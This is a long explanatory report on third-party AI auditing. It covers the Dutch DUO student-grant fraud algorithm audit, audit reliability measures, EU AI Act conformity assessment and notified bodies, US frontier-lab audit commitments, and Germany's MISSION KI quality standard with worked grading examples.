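# Third-party AI audits and the evidence that they are reliable

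## What a third-party AI audit is and what would make it reliable

In a third-party AI audit, an organisation independent of both the developer and the customer examines an AI system, or the company that builds it, against stated criteria. The company or agency under examination is the auditee. The idea comes from financial and safety auditing. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament began to require company directors to issue audited accounts to investors, and traces safety auditing to the factories of the Industrial Revolution. AI auditing is far newer, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, in *Going pro* (2025), found the field fragmented and the work largely ad hoc.

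### One audit from start to finish

From 2012 to 2023 DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a scoring rule to help pick which students to check for fraud. Students who live away from their parents get a bigger grant, and some claimed it while living at home. The rule used a student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' address to produce a score from 0 to 180, which put the student in one of six risk categories. DUO's analysts then used the category to help them choose whom to investigate.

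Journalists found that the checks fell heavily on students with a migration background. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that the education minister halted the algorithm and commissioned an investigation, and that the accountancy firm PwC concluded the system had discriminated indirectly. "Indirectly" means that the rule did not use origin itself but used facts that tend to go along with it. At that point nobody had reliable figures on students' origins, and the work relied on surnames and assessments. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, then examined the case with better data.

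*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, by Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, tests one algorithm against the criterion that students with a non-European migration background should be no more likely to get a "high risk" label than students with a Dutch or European one. DUO supplied non-public records, and the national statistics office supplied aggregated figures on country of birth and origin, which privacy law often prevents auditors from obtaining. The audit found that students with a non-European migration background were more likely to get the label. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that even among students rated low risk, inspectors visited those of non-European descent more often. This suggests that the people choosing whom to visit contributed to the disparity, as well as the score.

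Before an auditor publishes, the audited organization should get a chance to correct factual errors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want this step to be structured and to give the company no undue influence over the conclusions. In a case like DUO's, a legitimate correction might be that the auditor misread a category code, but embarrassment at the finding would not be grounds for a change.

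The auditor then issues a report, and others decide whether and how to act on it. After PwC reported its findings, the Dutch government apologised and later, in 2024, announced EUR 61 million in compensation.

An audit of one scoring rule can rely mostly on data, but broader audits also need people and documents. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried out such a method on a tool that a public agency was still testing for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed seven people for one to two hours each, including three who would use the tool's output. Under their method, the auditor also collects data, source code, models and documentation, then grades the system on a long rubric from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading". The report ends with one of four overall ratings, the lowest of which is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation".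 This rating is sensible because it stops an auditor who saw too little from issuing a pass. The method also lists affected communities among the people to interview, but none of the seven was interviewed in that role.

### The vocabulary

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, defines an audit as gathering relevant information about something and evaluating that information objectively to determine how far the thing meets requirements set beforehand. Several related terms have narrower or wider meanings.

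| Term | Meaning | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A technical test of what a model or system does, which an audit may use as evidence | Developers, auditors, researchers |
| Conformity assessment | A procedure to show that something meets legal or standard requirements | The provider or an outside body |
| Certification | A formal statement that a product, system or organisation meets a standard | An outside body |
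| Accreditation | A formal finding that an auditor or laboratory is competent and impartial for a defined kind of work | Usually a national body |
| Assurance | The wider activity of giving others justified confidence in a system | Any of the above |

A firm can advertise an "accredited" certificate only if the firm is certified and its auditor is accredited. Neither certification nor accreditation is a warranty. According to a note in the ISO/IEC text, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, a statement of conformity does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee.

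The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, but the assessment need not involve an outsider. In certain cases a notified body, which is an organisation designated by a member state, carries it out. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives biometric systems such as facial recognition as an example. But Holstege and colleagues describe the Act's duties for high-risk systems as predominantly self-regulatory.

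Whether an assessment is first-, second- or third-party depends on the assessor's stake in the result. A company that checks its own product does first-party work, and so does a consultant whom the company hires and controls. Second-party work comes from someone with a user's interest, such as a buyer inspecting a supplier. ISO/IEC also counts consumer groups and regulators who enforce consumer protection law as second parties. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

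Authors use "audit" and "assurance" differently. Kim and colleagues reserve "audit" for somewhat punitive checks on a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and call their own broader and more constructive method "assurance". Brundage and colleagues use "audit" at least as broadly as Kim and colleagues use "assurance", and include ongoing examination of how a company works. Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* treats auditing and certification as types of assurance. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) would call a product team's check of its own work "evaluation" or "assurance" and keep "audit" for more independent scrutiny. The US Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, uses "third-party AI assessment" as its umbrella term for this kind of work.

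When a company tells buyers that its AI system "has been audited", it may mean that someone with no ties to the company tested the system on real cases, or that a consultant read the company's policies. Buyers can learn little from the claim unless the company also says who did the audit and which criteria they used.

### Management, application, company

Auditors examine three different things. The first is an organisation's management processes, which cover who is responsible for an AI system, how staff assess risks and what they document. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for these processes. The second is a single AI application in its setting, such as DUO's fraud checks. The third is a frontier AI company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call a company "frontier" if its general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best.

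Passing an audit of management processes is weak evidence about any one application, as the DUO case illustrates. Suppose that an auditor had examined only the agency's processes in 2015 (no such audit appears in the record). The auditor would have found a written scoring rule, defined risk categories and operating instructions for the analysts, and could have passed all of it. Yet the rule was steering inspectors towards one group of students, and did so for more than ten years before anyone noticed. A sharper auditor might have asked whether DUO had ever tested the rule for indirect discrimination. A "no" would have been a useful finding, but after a "yes" somebody would still have had to compare the outcomes to learn whether the test was any good and what it showed.

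Kim and colleagues account for this gap by grading process and outcome separately in their rubric. On the row about fit with existing work, a team can get the top process grade by getting its plan for integrating the tool approved, but the bottom outcome grade because the old way of working was better. They assume that good processes tend to produce good systems, and acknowledge that their framework does not test this.

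An audit of a frontier company covers more than either of these. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", which are conclusions about the whole drawn from tests of one part. A model can do well in every test even if the company protects it poorly from theft or uses a more dangerous model internally that customers never see. So they want outside reviews to cover the company's computing hardware and internal decision-making as well as its models.

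### Four questions for the evidence

An audit can follow a written method and still be unreliable. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier review in which about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI lacked even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective. Whether to trust an audit's verdict depends on the answers to four questions.

An audit is valid if it measures the right thing. The DUO auditors measured the gap between two groups in how often the rule classified them as high risk. Under EU law, a court may accept such a gap if the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, so the gap alone does not establish indirect discrimination. Holstege and colleagues offer their method only as a starting point for human experts.

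Validity also depends on testing at the right level. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) borrows a rule from aerospace that a fault in the whole system calls for a test of the whole system. AI practice is far from following this rule. In a count the paper cites, more than 57% of responsible-AI measures targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system. At DUO, a test of the scoring rule alone would have missed the extra visits to low-risk students.

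An audit is **repeatable** if a second competent team would reach the same conclusion. PwC and Algorithm Audit agreed about DUO, and the effect looked stronger with the better data, which is encouraging, though it is only one case. Holstege and colleagues later reanalysed the algorithm without using data on origin. Their software sorted students into groups by repeatedly splitting the group in which the risk label varied most, then identified the group that fared worst. Students in that group were more often in vocational education, living near their parents, and aged 15–18 or 25–50, which fitted the earlier statistics. But several of the researchers work at Algorithm Audit and the earlier result was already known, so the reanalysis was not a blind second opinion.

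Audits that rest on judgement are harder to make reliable. For example, one process row in the rubric from Kim and colleagues distinguishes "Basic" from "Intermediate" partly by saying that the first has "room for improvement" and the second has "some room for improvement". Two careful people could easily disagree about which rating applies.

An audit can miss a real fault or report a false one. The detection rate is the share of real faults that a method finds, and a false alarm is a fault reported in a sound system. To measure either kind of error, someone must know the right answer independently of the audit, for instance because a researcher planted the fault. Holstege and colleagues had such an answer from the statistics office, and their software found the disparity, but one success is not enough to establish a detection rate.

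They were more careful about false alarms, because software that searches for the worst-treated group will always find some group that looks badly treated, even in random data. So they searched for groups in one part of the data, tested them on another part, and required stronger evidence the more groups they compared. In their tests, this kept the software from reporting differences that did not exist. The housing pilot cannot provide either figure, since nobody knew how many problems the tool really had. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say that properly testing effectiveness would require a randomised study over several years.

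An audit is more reliable if the auditor is free to report bad news. ISO/IEC distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the result. An independent auditor may still not be impartial, for example because it hopes for next year's contract. Independence can also make access harder to get. CDT (2025) ranks assessments by independence and puts self-assessment at the bottom, but grants that insiders' direct access can make their work thorough. Outsiders have to negotiate for access. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers usually grant it through private contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. At DUO, a minister commissioned the first investigation, and its result led his own government to apologise. Many private organisations could have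 kept such a result quiet.

### What a pass means

An example with invented numbers shows how these questions bear on a verdict. Take 100 AI systems, of which 10 have a serious fault. An audit finds 70% of the faults and wrongly fails 5% of the sound systems. On average the results look like this:

| | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty systems | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Sound systems | 4.5 | 85.5 | 90 |
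| Total | 11.5 | 88.5 | 100 |

Of the 88.5 systems that pass, 3 are faulty, or 3.4%. Before the audit, the chance that a system was faulty was 10%, so a pass lowers that chance by about two-thirds. Of the 11.5 that fail, 7 are faulty, or 61%. Nearly four in ten failed systems are sound, which is a good reason to let the auditee correct factual errors before publication.

In general, if p is the share of systems that are faulty, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of passed systems that are faulty is

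p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

The answer depends heavily on p, which is a property of the market rather than the auditor. If 50 of the 100 systems were faulty, the same audit would pass 15 faulty systems and 47.5 sound ones, so a system that passed would have a 24% chance of being faulty.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of an audit's reliability. In the original example, the audit gives the right verdict on 92.5 systems out of 100, but an audit that passed every system would get 90 right and find no faults.

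Now suppose that the auditor depends on its clients and changes half of its fails to passes at random. It now fails 3.5 faulty systems and 2.25 sound ones, so a failed system still has a 61% chance of being faulty. But 6.5 of the 94.25 systems it passes are faulty, which doubles the chance that a passed system is faulty to 6.9%. Someone who checked only the systems that the auditor failed would not detect the problem.

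## Who sells AI audits, who buys them and which laws create demand

Most of Europe's big AI auditors started out inspecting other things. Germany's TÜV companies go back to nineteenth-century associations that checked steam boilers, Bureau Veritas began by telling insurers which ships were sound, and the accounting firms audited company books. They all carried their existing services over to AI, so two "AI audits" can involve quite different work.

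### The suppliers and what they sell

Inspection and certification companies mostly sell certificates. BSI, Bureau Veritas, DEKRA and several TÜV companies offer one under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. The auditor reads a company's policies and risk records, then interviews staff and samples files to see whether people follow the policies. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the competence of the firms that issue the certificate. Since 2021, France's state testing laboratory, LNE, has offered its own certificate for the process by which a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains AI systems.

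Some of these companies are preparing for work that the law will create. In 2023, several TÜV companies founded a joint venture, TÜV AI.Lab, to develop test criteria for the EU's AI Act. It runs a free online tool that helps companies work out the risk class of their AI systems. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, has its own testing institute and has published a scheme for describing how trustworthy an AI product is, somewhat like the energy label on a fridge.

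Accounting firms sell a wider mix of services. PwC's investigation of DUO examined one application, but the large firms also review companies' AI controls, help them prepare for standards, and carry out many of the yearly audits of big online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Accounting firms and inspection companies are also becoming less distinct. For example, PwC's German firm and DEKRA set up a joint venture, CertifAI, to test AI systems.

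Specialist firms focus on the AI systems themselves. European examples include LatticeFlow AI in Zurich, Giskard in Paris, Holistic AI in London and Eticas in Barcelona. In the United States, BABL AI checks hiring tools under New York City's bias-audit law. Much of what specialists sell is software that developers run on their own models. Developers who use it this way are doing first-party testing and should not describe the result as an outside audit.

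In 2021, Fraunhofer IAIS, a German public research institute, published a catalogue for assessing AI applications. It also examines applications for companies and worked with several of the suppliers above on MISSION KI, a German quality standard for AI. Non-profits are a smaller group. Algorithm Audit works mainly on public-sector systems such as DUO's. METR in California tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, and Apollo Research in London tests them for deceptive behaviour. These evaluators produce a report but don't issue a certificate.

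Lawyers also carry out audits. A legal audit starts with working out which duties apply to a system, and this is hard when the law keeps changing. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reprints the whole Act with the changes in green and red.

| Product | What the auditor examines | Typical sellers | What the buyer still does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
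| Management-system certificate | Policies, responsibilities, risk records | BSI, Bureau Veritas, DEKRA, TÜV companies | Whether any one application works well |
| Application test | One system's outputs, on test cases or real ones | Fraunhofer IAIS, specialist firms | How the company handles its other systems, or the next version of this one |
| Readiness review | The gap between present practice and a standard or law | Accounting firms, consultancies | Whether the company would pass |
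| Legal audit | Which duties apply and whether the documents meet them | Law firms, accounting firms | Whether the documents describe the system accurately |
| Frontier evaluation | A model's abilities and behaviour | METR, Apollo Research | How well the company protects and governs the model |

The readiness review is the easiest of these to oversell. It ends with a list of things to fix, but a company that fixes none of them can still truthfully tell customers that a well-known firm reviewed its AI.

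### How big the market is

The best official figures come from the UK. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that 524 firms in the UK supplied AI assurance goods and services, and that they employed about 12,600 people and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added. Only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance.

Those numbers cover assurance in general, including software tools and advice. Independent audits make up an unknown share of the £1.01 billion, and that share could easily be small.

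The EU has no comparable official figure. European business statistics put testing and certification in one class, "technical testing and analysis", which also includes roadworthiness tests for cars, and they count accounting firms elsewhere, so nobody can extract a figure for AI audits from them. Commercial research firms publish forecasts for "AI governance", but these cover different products and are a poor guide to how many audits anyone buys.

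### What the AI Act requires

Under the AI Act, providers do their own conformity assessments for most kinds of high-risk use. This limits what ought to be the largest source of demand for third-party audits in Europe.

A system can be high-risk either because its use is on the Act's own list (Annex III), which includes biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement, or because it is part of a product that other EU safety laws already cover, such as a lift or a medical device. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues at Germany's national accreditation body describe the assessment routes for these systems. They wrote before the latest amendment to the Act, but it did not change the rules for the listed uses.

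For every listed use except biometrics, the provider follows "internal control", which means it checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act without a notified body. So a company that sells software for rejecting job applicants can approve the software itself. If the Act had covered DUO's scoring rule as a high-risk system for public benefits, DUO would have assessed its own rule.

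Biometric systems are the exception, and only partly. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards, meaning European standards that the Commission has recognised for this purpose, or the Commission's own common specifications, can choose between internal control and a notified body. If the standards do not exist yet, or the provider has applied only some of them, it must use a notified body, which examines both its quality management and its technical documentation. (For police, immigration and asylum authorities, a public authority takes the notified body's place.)

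Late standards therefore create work for notified bodies only until the standards are finished. A company that spends heavily on becoming a notified body for biometrics may soon find that many of its customers no longer need it.

### AI inside regulated products

For AI in products, the provider follows the assessment procedure set by the law covering that product, which often involves a notified body. Most compulsory outside assessments are likely to be of this kind. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the rules in July 2026.

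Under the amended text, putting AI into a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to hire an outside assessor. If the product's law lets manufacturers assess their own products after applying harmonised standards, they can still do so, provided they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The Act's test for AI in products is also circular, because it treats the AI as high-risk only if the product's own law already requires a third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues object that those laws sorted products by risk without considering what risks AI might add. One of their examples is custom-made medical software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment, where a wrong decision could kill someone. Medical device law does not require an outside assessment of this software, so the test for products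 does not make it high-risk either.

The amendment did fix another problem they raise. Several of the older product procedures don't include an audit of the manufacturer's quality management, though this audit is central to the AI Act's own procedures. The new Article 43(3) adds it for AI in all of these products.

It also preserves notified bodies' right to examine training, validation and test data. The draft would have dropped this right, and BSI (2026) had asked lawmakers to restore it. BSI has a commercial interest, since clients pay for dataset examinations, but its argument is good because the documents alone would not have revealed the disparity at DUO.

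The amendment removes machinery from the products to which the AI Act's requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Jacobs and colleagues note that machinery law already requires an outside assessment where self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function. Inspection companies therefore keep that business under a different law.

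| System | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, standards missing or partly applied | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring and education | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's law names, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

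The duties for listed uses were due in August 2026 and those for products a year later, but legislators postponed both because standards and national authorities were running late.

A provider can postpone the assessment further by lawfully putting at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date. It can then keep selling the same type and model without an assessment under the Act until it significantly changes the design, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The rule gives companies a reason to launch in 2027 and then avoid significant design changes. A buyer in 2029 could easily be choosing between two similar products of which only the newer has been assessed.

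The regulation also creates some demand from regulators. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, may appoint independent auditors to help it monitor the systems under its authority. If one of those systems needs a third-party assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for the assessment but must have a notified body carry it out, and the provider pays that body directly.

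The Act originally let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, the kind of data DUO's first investigators lacked, to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that deploy such systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI, but does not oblige them to look for bias. One condition is that other parties must not receive or access the data. Read literally, this could mean that an outside auditor designs a test but the auditee has to run it.

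### Notified bodies and what holds them up

To become a notified body under the Act, a company applies to its country's notifying authority, which checks its independence and competence and then informs the Commission and the other member states. A designation covers only certain kinds of system, identified by codes. The amendment lists eleven codes for product laws, three for biometrics (remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition) and eight for types of technology. A body that can assess image analysis in medical devices may therefore lack authority to assess a generative system in the same hospital.

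The number of bodies designated under the AI Act in late 2026 is uncertain. According to the European Commission's *Article 35* page, the Commission gives each body a number and keeps an up-to-date public list. Anyone dealing with an auditor that calls itself "notified" should look it up there and check its codes, because a company can be a notified body for medical devices or lifts without being designated under the AI Act.

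Delays arose because member states were late in setting up their national authorities. A company cannot apply until its own country has an authority to receive the application. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, notes that naming these authorities was one of member states' first tasks after the Act entered into force in August 2024.

Team-NB, the association of Europe's notified bodies for medical devices, blames lawmakers because its members cannot begin the designation procedure until the EU and their own governments have adopted implementing acts, which it thought might happen in early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and then assess the devices before the duties apply in August 2028. Team-NB expects bottlenecks and had been warning of a shortage of reviewers since at least October 2025, as Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro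 Roundup*. An association of auditors can be expected to ask for more time and simpler procedures, but the Omnibus itself cites delays in standards and national governance as reasons for moving the dates.

If Team-NB's timetable is right, few or none of its members will hold a designation by the end of 2026. The schedule could be even tighter for biometrics, where the duties start in December 2027. A body whose designation procedure opened in early 2027 would have less than a year to complete it and assess systems before then.

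The Omnibus contains two measures to ease the bottleneck. Companies seeking designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit a single application, where the product law provides for it. Existing notified bodies for products can assess AI before they have an AI Act designation if earlier checks covered certain points about their independence and competence, but they must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028.

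According to the regulation's preamble, the temporary power in the second measure lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire about six months before the product duties begin. But the article itself sets a deadline only for the application, and can be read as letting a body continue while its application is pending. Manufacturers of medical devices will want this settled well before 2028. The measure does not help with biometrics, which has no older product bodies to rely on.

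### Demand from the United States

American demand for audits of frontier companies has developed faster and is based on much less law. On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president presented it as a way of working with the companies instead of regulating them.

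The accord set no dates for its four commitments, but the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) are to hire an external auditor, form internal safety teams and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then to review compliance.

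The accord is voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling it "nonbinding". The deadline applies only to hiring the auditors, and no date has been set for them to finish, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31.

The order of the deadlines is also awkward. An audit needs criteria, but the companies' own standards for safety controls are due a month after they hire the people who might check them. An auditor hired in December could use that month to push for standards specific enough that a company could fail them, or it could end up checking each company against standards the company was comfortable setting.

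The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes measures that three states enacted in 2026, some of which the group helped to shape. Illinois requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. California passed two laws, one to develop standards for auditors and another to create a state register of auditors and bar unregistered firms from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia has only ordered a study of licensing, which could lead to a bill in 2027. California's main frontier law, from 2025, relies on companies to disclose how they manage risk and on government bodies to verify those disclosures, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026). Illinois adopted a similar framework and added the yearly audit.

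Demand for AI audits could outgrow the supply of good methods for doing them. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Legal deadlines don't make such evaluations easier to build, though steady paid work for assessors might.

### What buyers want from an audit

Until late 2027, the AI Act will not require an audit from most of the European companies that buy one. A company's reasons for buying an audit largely determine what it covers.

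Many companies seek certification to help them sell their products. A software company, for example, might receive a long questionnaire about its AI from each customer. It can answer many of the questions with a management-system certificate, whose logo customers recognise. This gives the company good reason to pick a standard that buyers know and to keep the certificate's scope manageable. The certificate states which activities it covers, but these may not include the product a customer is about to buy.

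Procurement can produce a more thorough audit because the customer writes the requirements. A city buying a tool to allocate housing could ask bidders only for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or it could also require an independent test of the tool's errors on the city's own past cases, broken down by group. The test is much closer to what the city needs to know, but it costs more, takes longer and needs data that the city may be reluctant to share.

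Munich Re, the German reinsurer, has for some years sold cover against AI models performing worse than promised. To price such a policy, an insurer needs to know how often the model fails and what each failure costs, which favours quantitative application tests. Insurers have little reason to pay for audits of harms that may never lead to a claim, such as an unfair score that causes an unnecessary home visit.

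Companies that want legal cover need a record showing that they took reasonable care, so they tend to ask for a review that goes through the law article by article and checks that a document exists for each duty. Testing is riskier for them, because once an auditor has put a serious fault in writing, the company must fix it or explain later why it did not. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise against commissioning a test if the client is not ready to act on the result. Customers who are shown a legal audit should ask whether the auditor ran the system at all.

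## How European auditors turn principles into a test method

An auditor who runs an AI system still has to decide what to test and which results are good enough. European policy documents supply principles such as fairness and transparency, but nobody can measure fairness directly, so someone first has to choose which facts about a system count as evidence of it. A series of German documents from 2021 to 2025 shows how researchers and inspection companies have made these choices.

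### From the Fraunhofer catalogue to MISSION KI

Fraunhofer IAIS published its assessment catalogue, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), in German in July 2021 and in English in January 2023. The catalogue is for both developers and auditors, and it divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The dimensions contain narrower risk areas. Reliability has five, including how the application performs in normal cases, how it handles disturbed inputs and whether it stays reliable as conditions change.

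Work on each dimension begins with an analysis of how much protection the application needs. A risk analysis follows, then objectives and criteria for deciding whether the application meets them. The developer's measures can concern the data, the AI component, the software around it or daily operation. An assessor then judges each risk area, summarises the results for the dimension and considers all six dimensions together.

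The catalogue sets no general thresholds. Poretschkin and colleagues argue that the right criteria depend on the use, since software that analyses job applications needs different ones from software that inspects car bodies. They are right, but this leaves whoever carries out the assessment to choose the criteria, which is the hardest decision. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) says the catalogue offers a procedure for developing "safeguarding arguments", which are reasoned cases that an application is trustworthy. Customers have to read such an argument to judge its strength.

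VDE's labelling scheme, VDE SPEC 90012 (April 2022), makes products easier to compare by grading them from A to G on transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) sets no minimum grade, so a city could require its suppliers to earn a B for privacy while a factory sets no privacy requirement.

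MISSION KI, an initiative led by acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering, combined the two approaches. The German government funded it from May 2023 to December 2025, providing €32.5 million according to acatech's project page, *MISSION KI*. The money also paid for data-sharing projects and start-up support, so the share spent on the quality standard is unknown.

In November 2023, Fraunhofer IAIS, VDE, PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, CertifAI and the AI Quality & Testing Hub joined together to create a voluntary quality label, according to acatech's *MISSION KI* (2023). Two years later, they presented the MISSION KI Quality Standard for Low-Risk AI and an online portal that takes a company through the assessment. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) names the same partners except CertifAI, and describes a procedure that companies can carry out on their own.

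### The MISSION KI procedure

The standard covers AI systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold and is meant mainly for start-ups and smaller companies. The fullest public summary is the *MISSION KI* entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools.

The company first describes what the system is for, its main components and interfaces, and where people will use it. This description defines the use case that the eventual result applies to. Sorting patients' messages for a receptionist and advising patients whether to see a doctor are different use cases, even if the same model does both.

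The company then carries out a protection needs analysis, working out how much damage a failure could do and rating the need for each requirement as high, moderate or low. It can leave out requirements that don't apply, under conditions set out in the analysis, but it must always include reliability.

The assessment itself follows a chain from values to criteria, indicators and observables, which MISSION KI took over from VDE SPEC 90012. (Its other main sources were the Fraunhofer catalogue and a set of criteria for AI cloud services from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security.) One chain in VDE SPEC 90012 looks like this:

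| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | Transparency |
| Criterion | Documentation of data sets |
| Indicator | Is the data's origin documented? |
| Observable for grade A | Structured datasheets give details of who collected the data, how they did it and how they handled the data |
| Observable for grade G | No documentation |

MISSION KI has six values, which it calls quality dimensions: reliability, transparency, non-discrimination, human supervision, data management and protection, and security against AI-specific attacks. It uses four grades instead of seven, from A for systems that fulfil the requirement most strongly to D for systems that don't meet it. Depending on the grade, the company may have to show that it carried out certain analyses, took certain measures or explicitly accepted the remaining risk. The company should back its grades with documents and technical tests.

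The higher levels of the chain don't logically determine the lower ones. Hauschke and Hildebrandt acknowledge this, quoting the 2020 report that introduced the model. People who agree on how important transparency is can still disagree about whether a datasheet is good evidence of it.

The company then combines its grades into one for each criterion and compares that grade with the protection need. A high need requires an A. The system passes only if every criterion reaches its minimum grade.

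The standard treats this verdict as a plausibility check. A pass means the documented measures appear appropriate for the needs the company identified. The standard does not quantify residual risk, the risk that remains after the measures, so a customer can't infer from a pass that the system will make fewer than, say, one serious error in a thousand cases.

The assessment ends with a report, and the standard provides a template for it. The result covers only the version the company assessed. It lapses if the system's purpose changes, if outside conditions change materially or if the company significantly modifies the system. These conditions are sensible, but their effect depends largely on what the company considers significant. A product with monthly updates could lose its valid result within weeks, and the company may be the only party able to notice.

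Outside validation is optional, so a MISSION KI pass is by default the result of a first-party assessment, however good the document behind it. Companies can also buy help. VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a service in which VDE and the customer start with a workshop, pass the assessment back and forth, and document the results together. This could easily produce better evidence than a small company would gather alone. But VDE sells the service as consulting, so buyers should not take VDE's name in the report as a sign of an independent verdict.

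### A triage aid and a power-grid optimiser

Two hypothetical products show how the procedure works. The first reads messages that patients send to a doctor's surgery and flags those that need a same-day answer. The second decides how to distribute electricity in a local grid.

Real products of this kind might be too risky for the standard to cover. The AI Act's high-risk list includes emergency triage systems and safety components in the electricity supply, and a triage aid could also count as a medical device. A developer would have to settle whether the standard applies before starting. The two examples are still useful to compare because their protection needs differ so much.

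For the triage aid, the developer rates reliability, non-discrimination and human oversight as high, because a missed message could leave someone seriously ill without help. It rates transparency as moderate. The optimiser's developer rates transparency and reliability as high and human oversight as moderate. Transparency is central because operators and regulators must be able to see why the system sent power where it did, while non-discrimination hardly matters because the decisions depend on technical quantities. The OECD entry gives the same reasoning for power distribution.

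The indicators, grades and remaining needs in this example are invented, and the example assumes that a moderate need requires at least a B. The arithmetic comes from VDE SPEC 90012, with the scale shortened to four grades, and MISSION KI may combine grades differently. Each grade becomes a penalty score (A = 0, B = 1, C = 2, D = 3). The assessor averages the scores within a criterion, rounds the average to a whole number and converts it back into a grade. A half rounds up, towards the worse grade.

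Suppose that both products get the same grades on four indicators per criterion:

| Criterion | Grades | Average | Result | Triage aid | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance and robustness | A, A, A, B | 0.25 | A | High need: pass | High need: pass |
| Avoiding unjustified distortions | A, A, A, C | 0.5 | B | High need: fail | Not applicable |
| Traceability and documentation | A, A, B, B | 0.5 | B | Moderate need: pass | High need: fail |
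| Human supervision | A, A, A, B | 0.25 | A | High need: pass | Moderate need: pass |

Both fail overall, the triage aid because of possible discrimination and the optimiser because of its documentation.

The triage aid got its C on an indicator that covers whether the developer compares how often the system misses urgent messages from different groups of patients. Suppose an A requires comparing all the groups that matter at the surgery, a B most of them, and a C only age and sex. The developer never checked patients who write in their second language. If it extends the comparison enough to earn a B, the average drops to 0.25, which raises the criterion's grade to an A, and the triage aid passes.

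The method has worked so far. One weak grade exposed a gap that the developer had to close to pass. But the triage aid could also have passed without any extra work for those patients.

The developer could have rated the need for non-discrimination as moderate, and the original B would then have been enough. Changing this rating is the easiest way to change the verdict, and it happens before grading begins. An outside reviewer with only a day should probably spend much of it on the protection needs analysis.

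A single bad grade also counts for less in a criterion with many easy questions than in one with a few hard ones. Adding a fifth indicator with an A to the criterion lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.4, which rounds to an A despite the C. With seven indicators, even six As and a D would round to an A, because the average is 3/7, or about 0.43.

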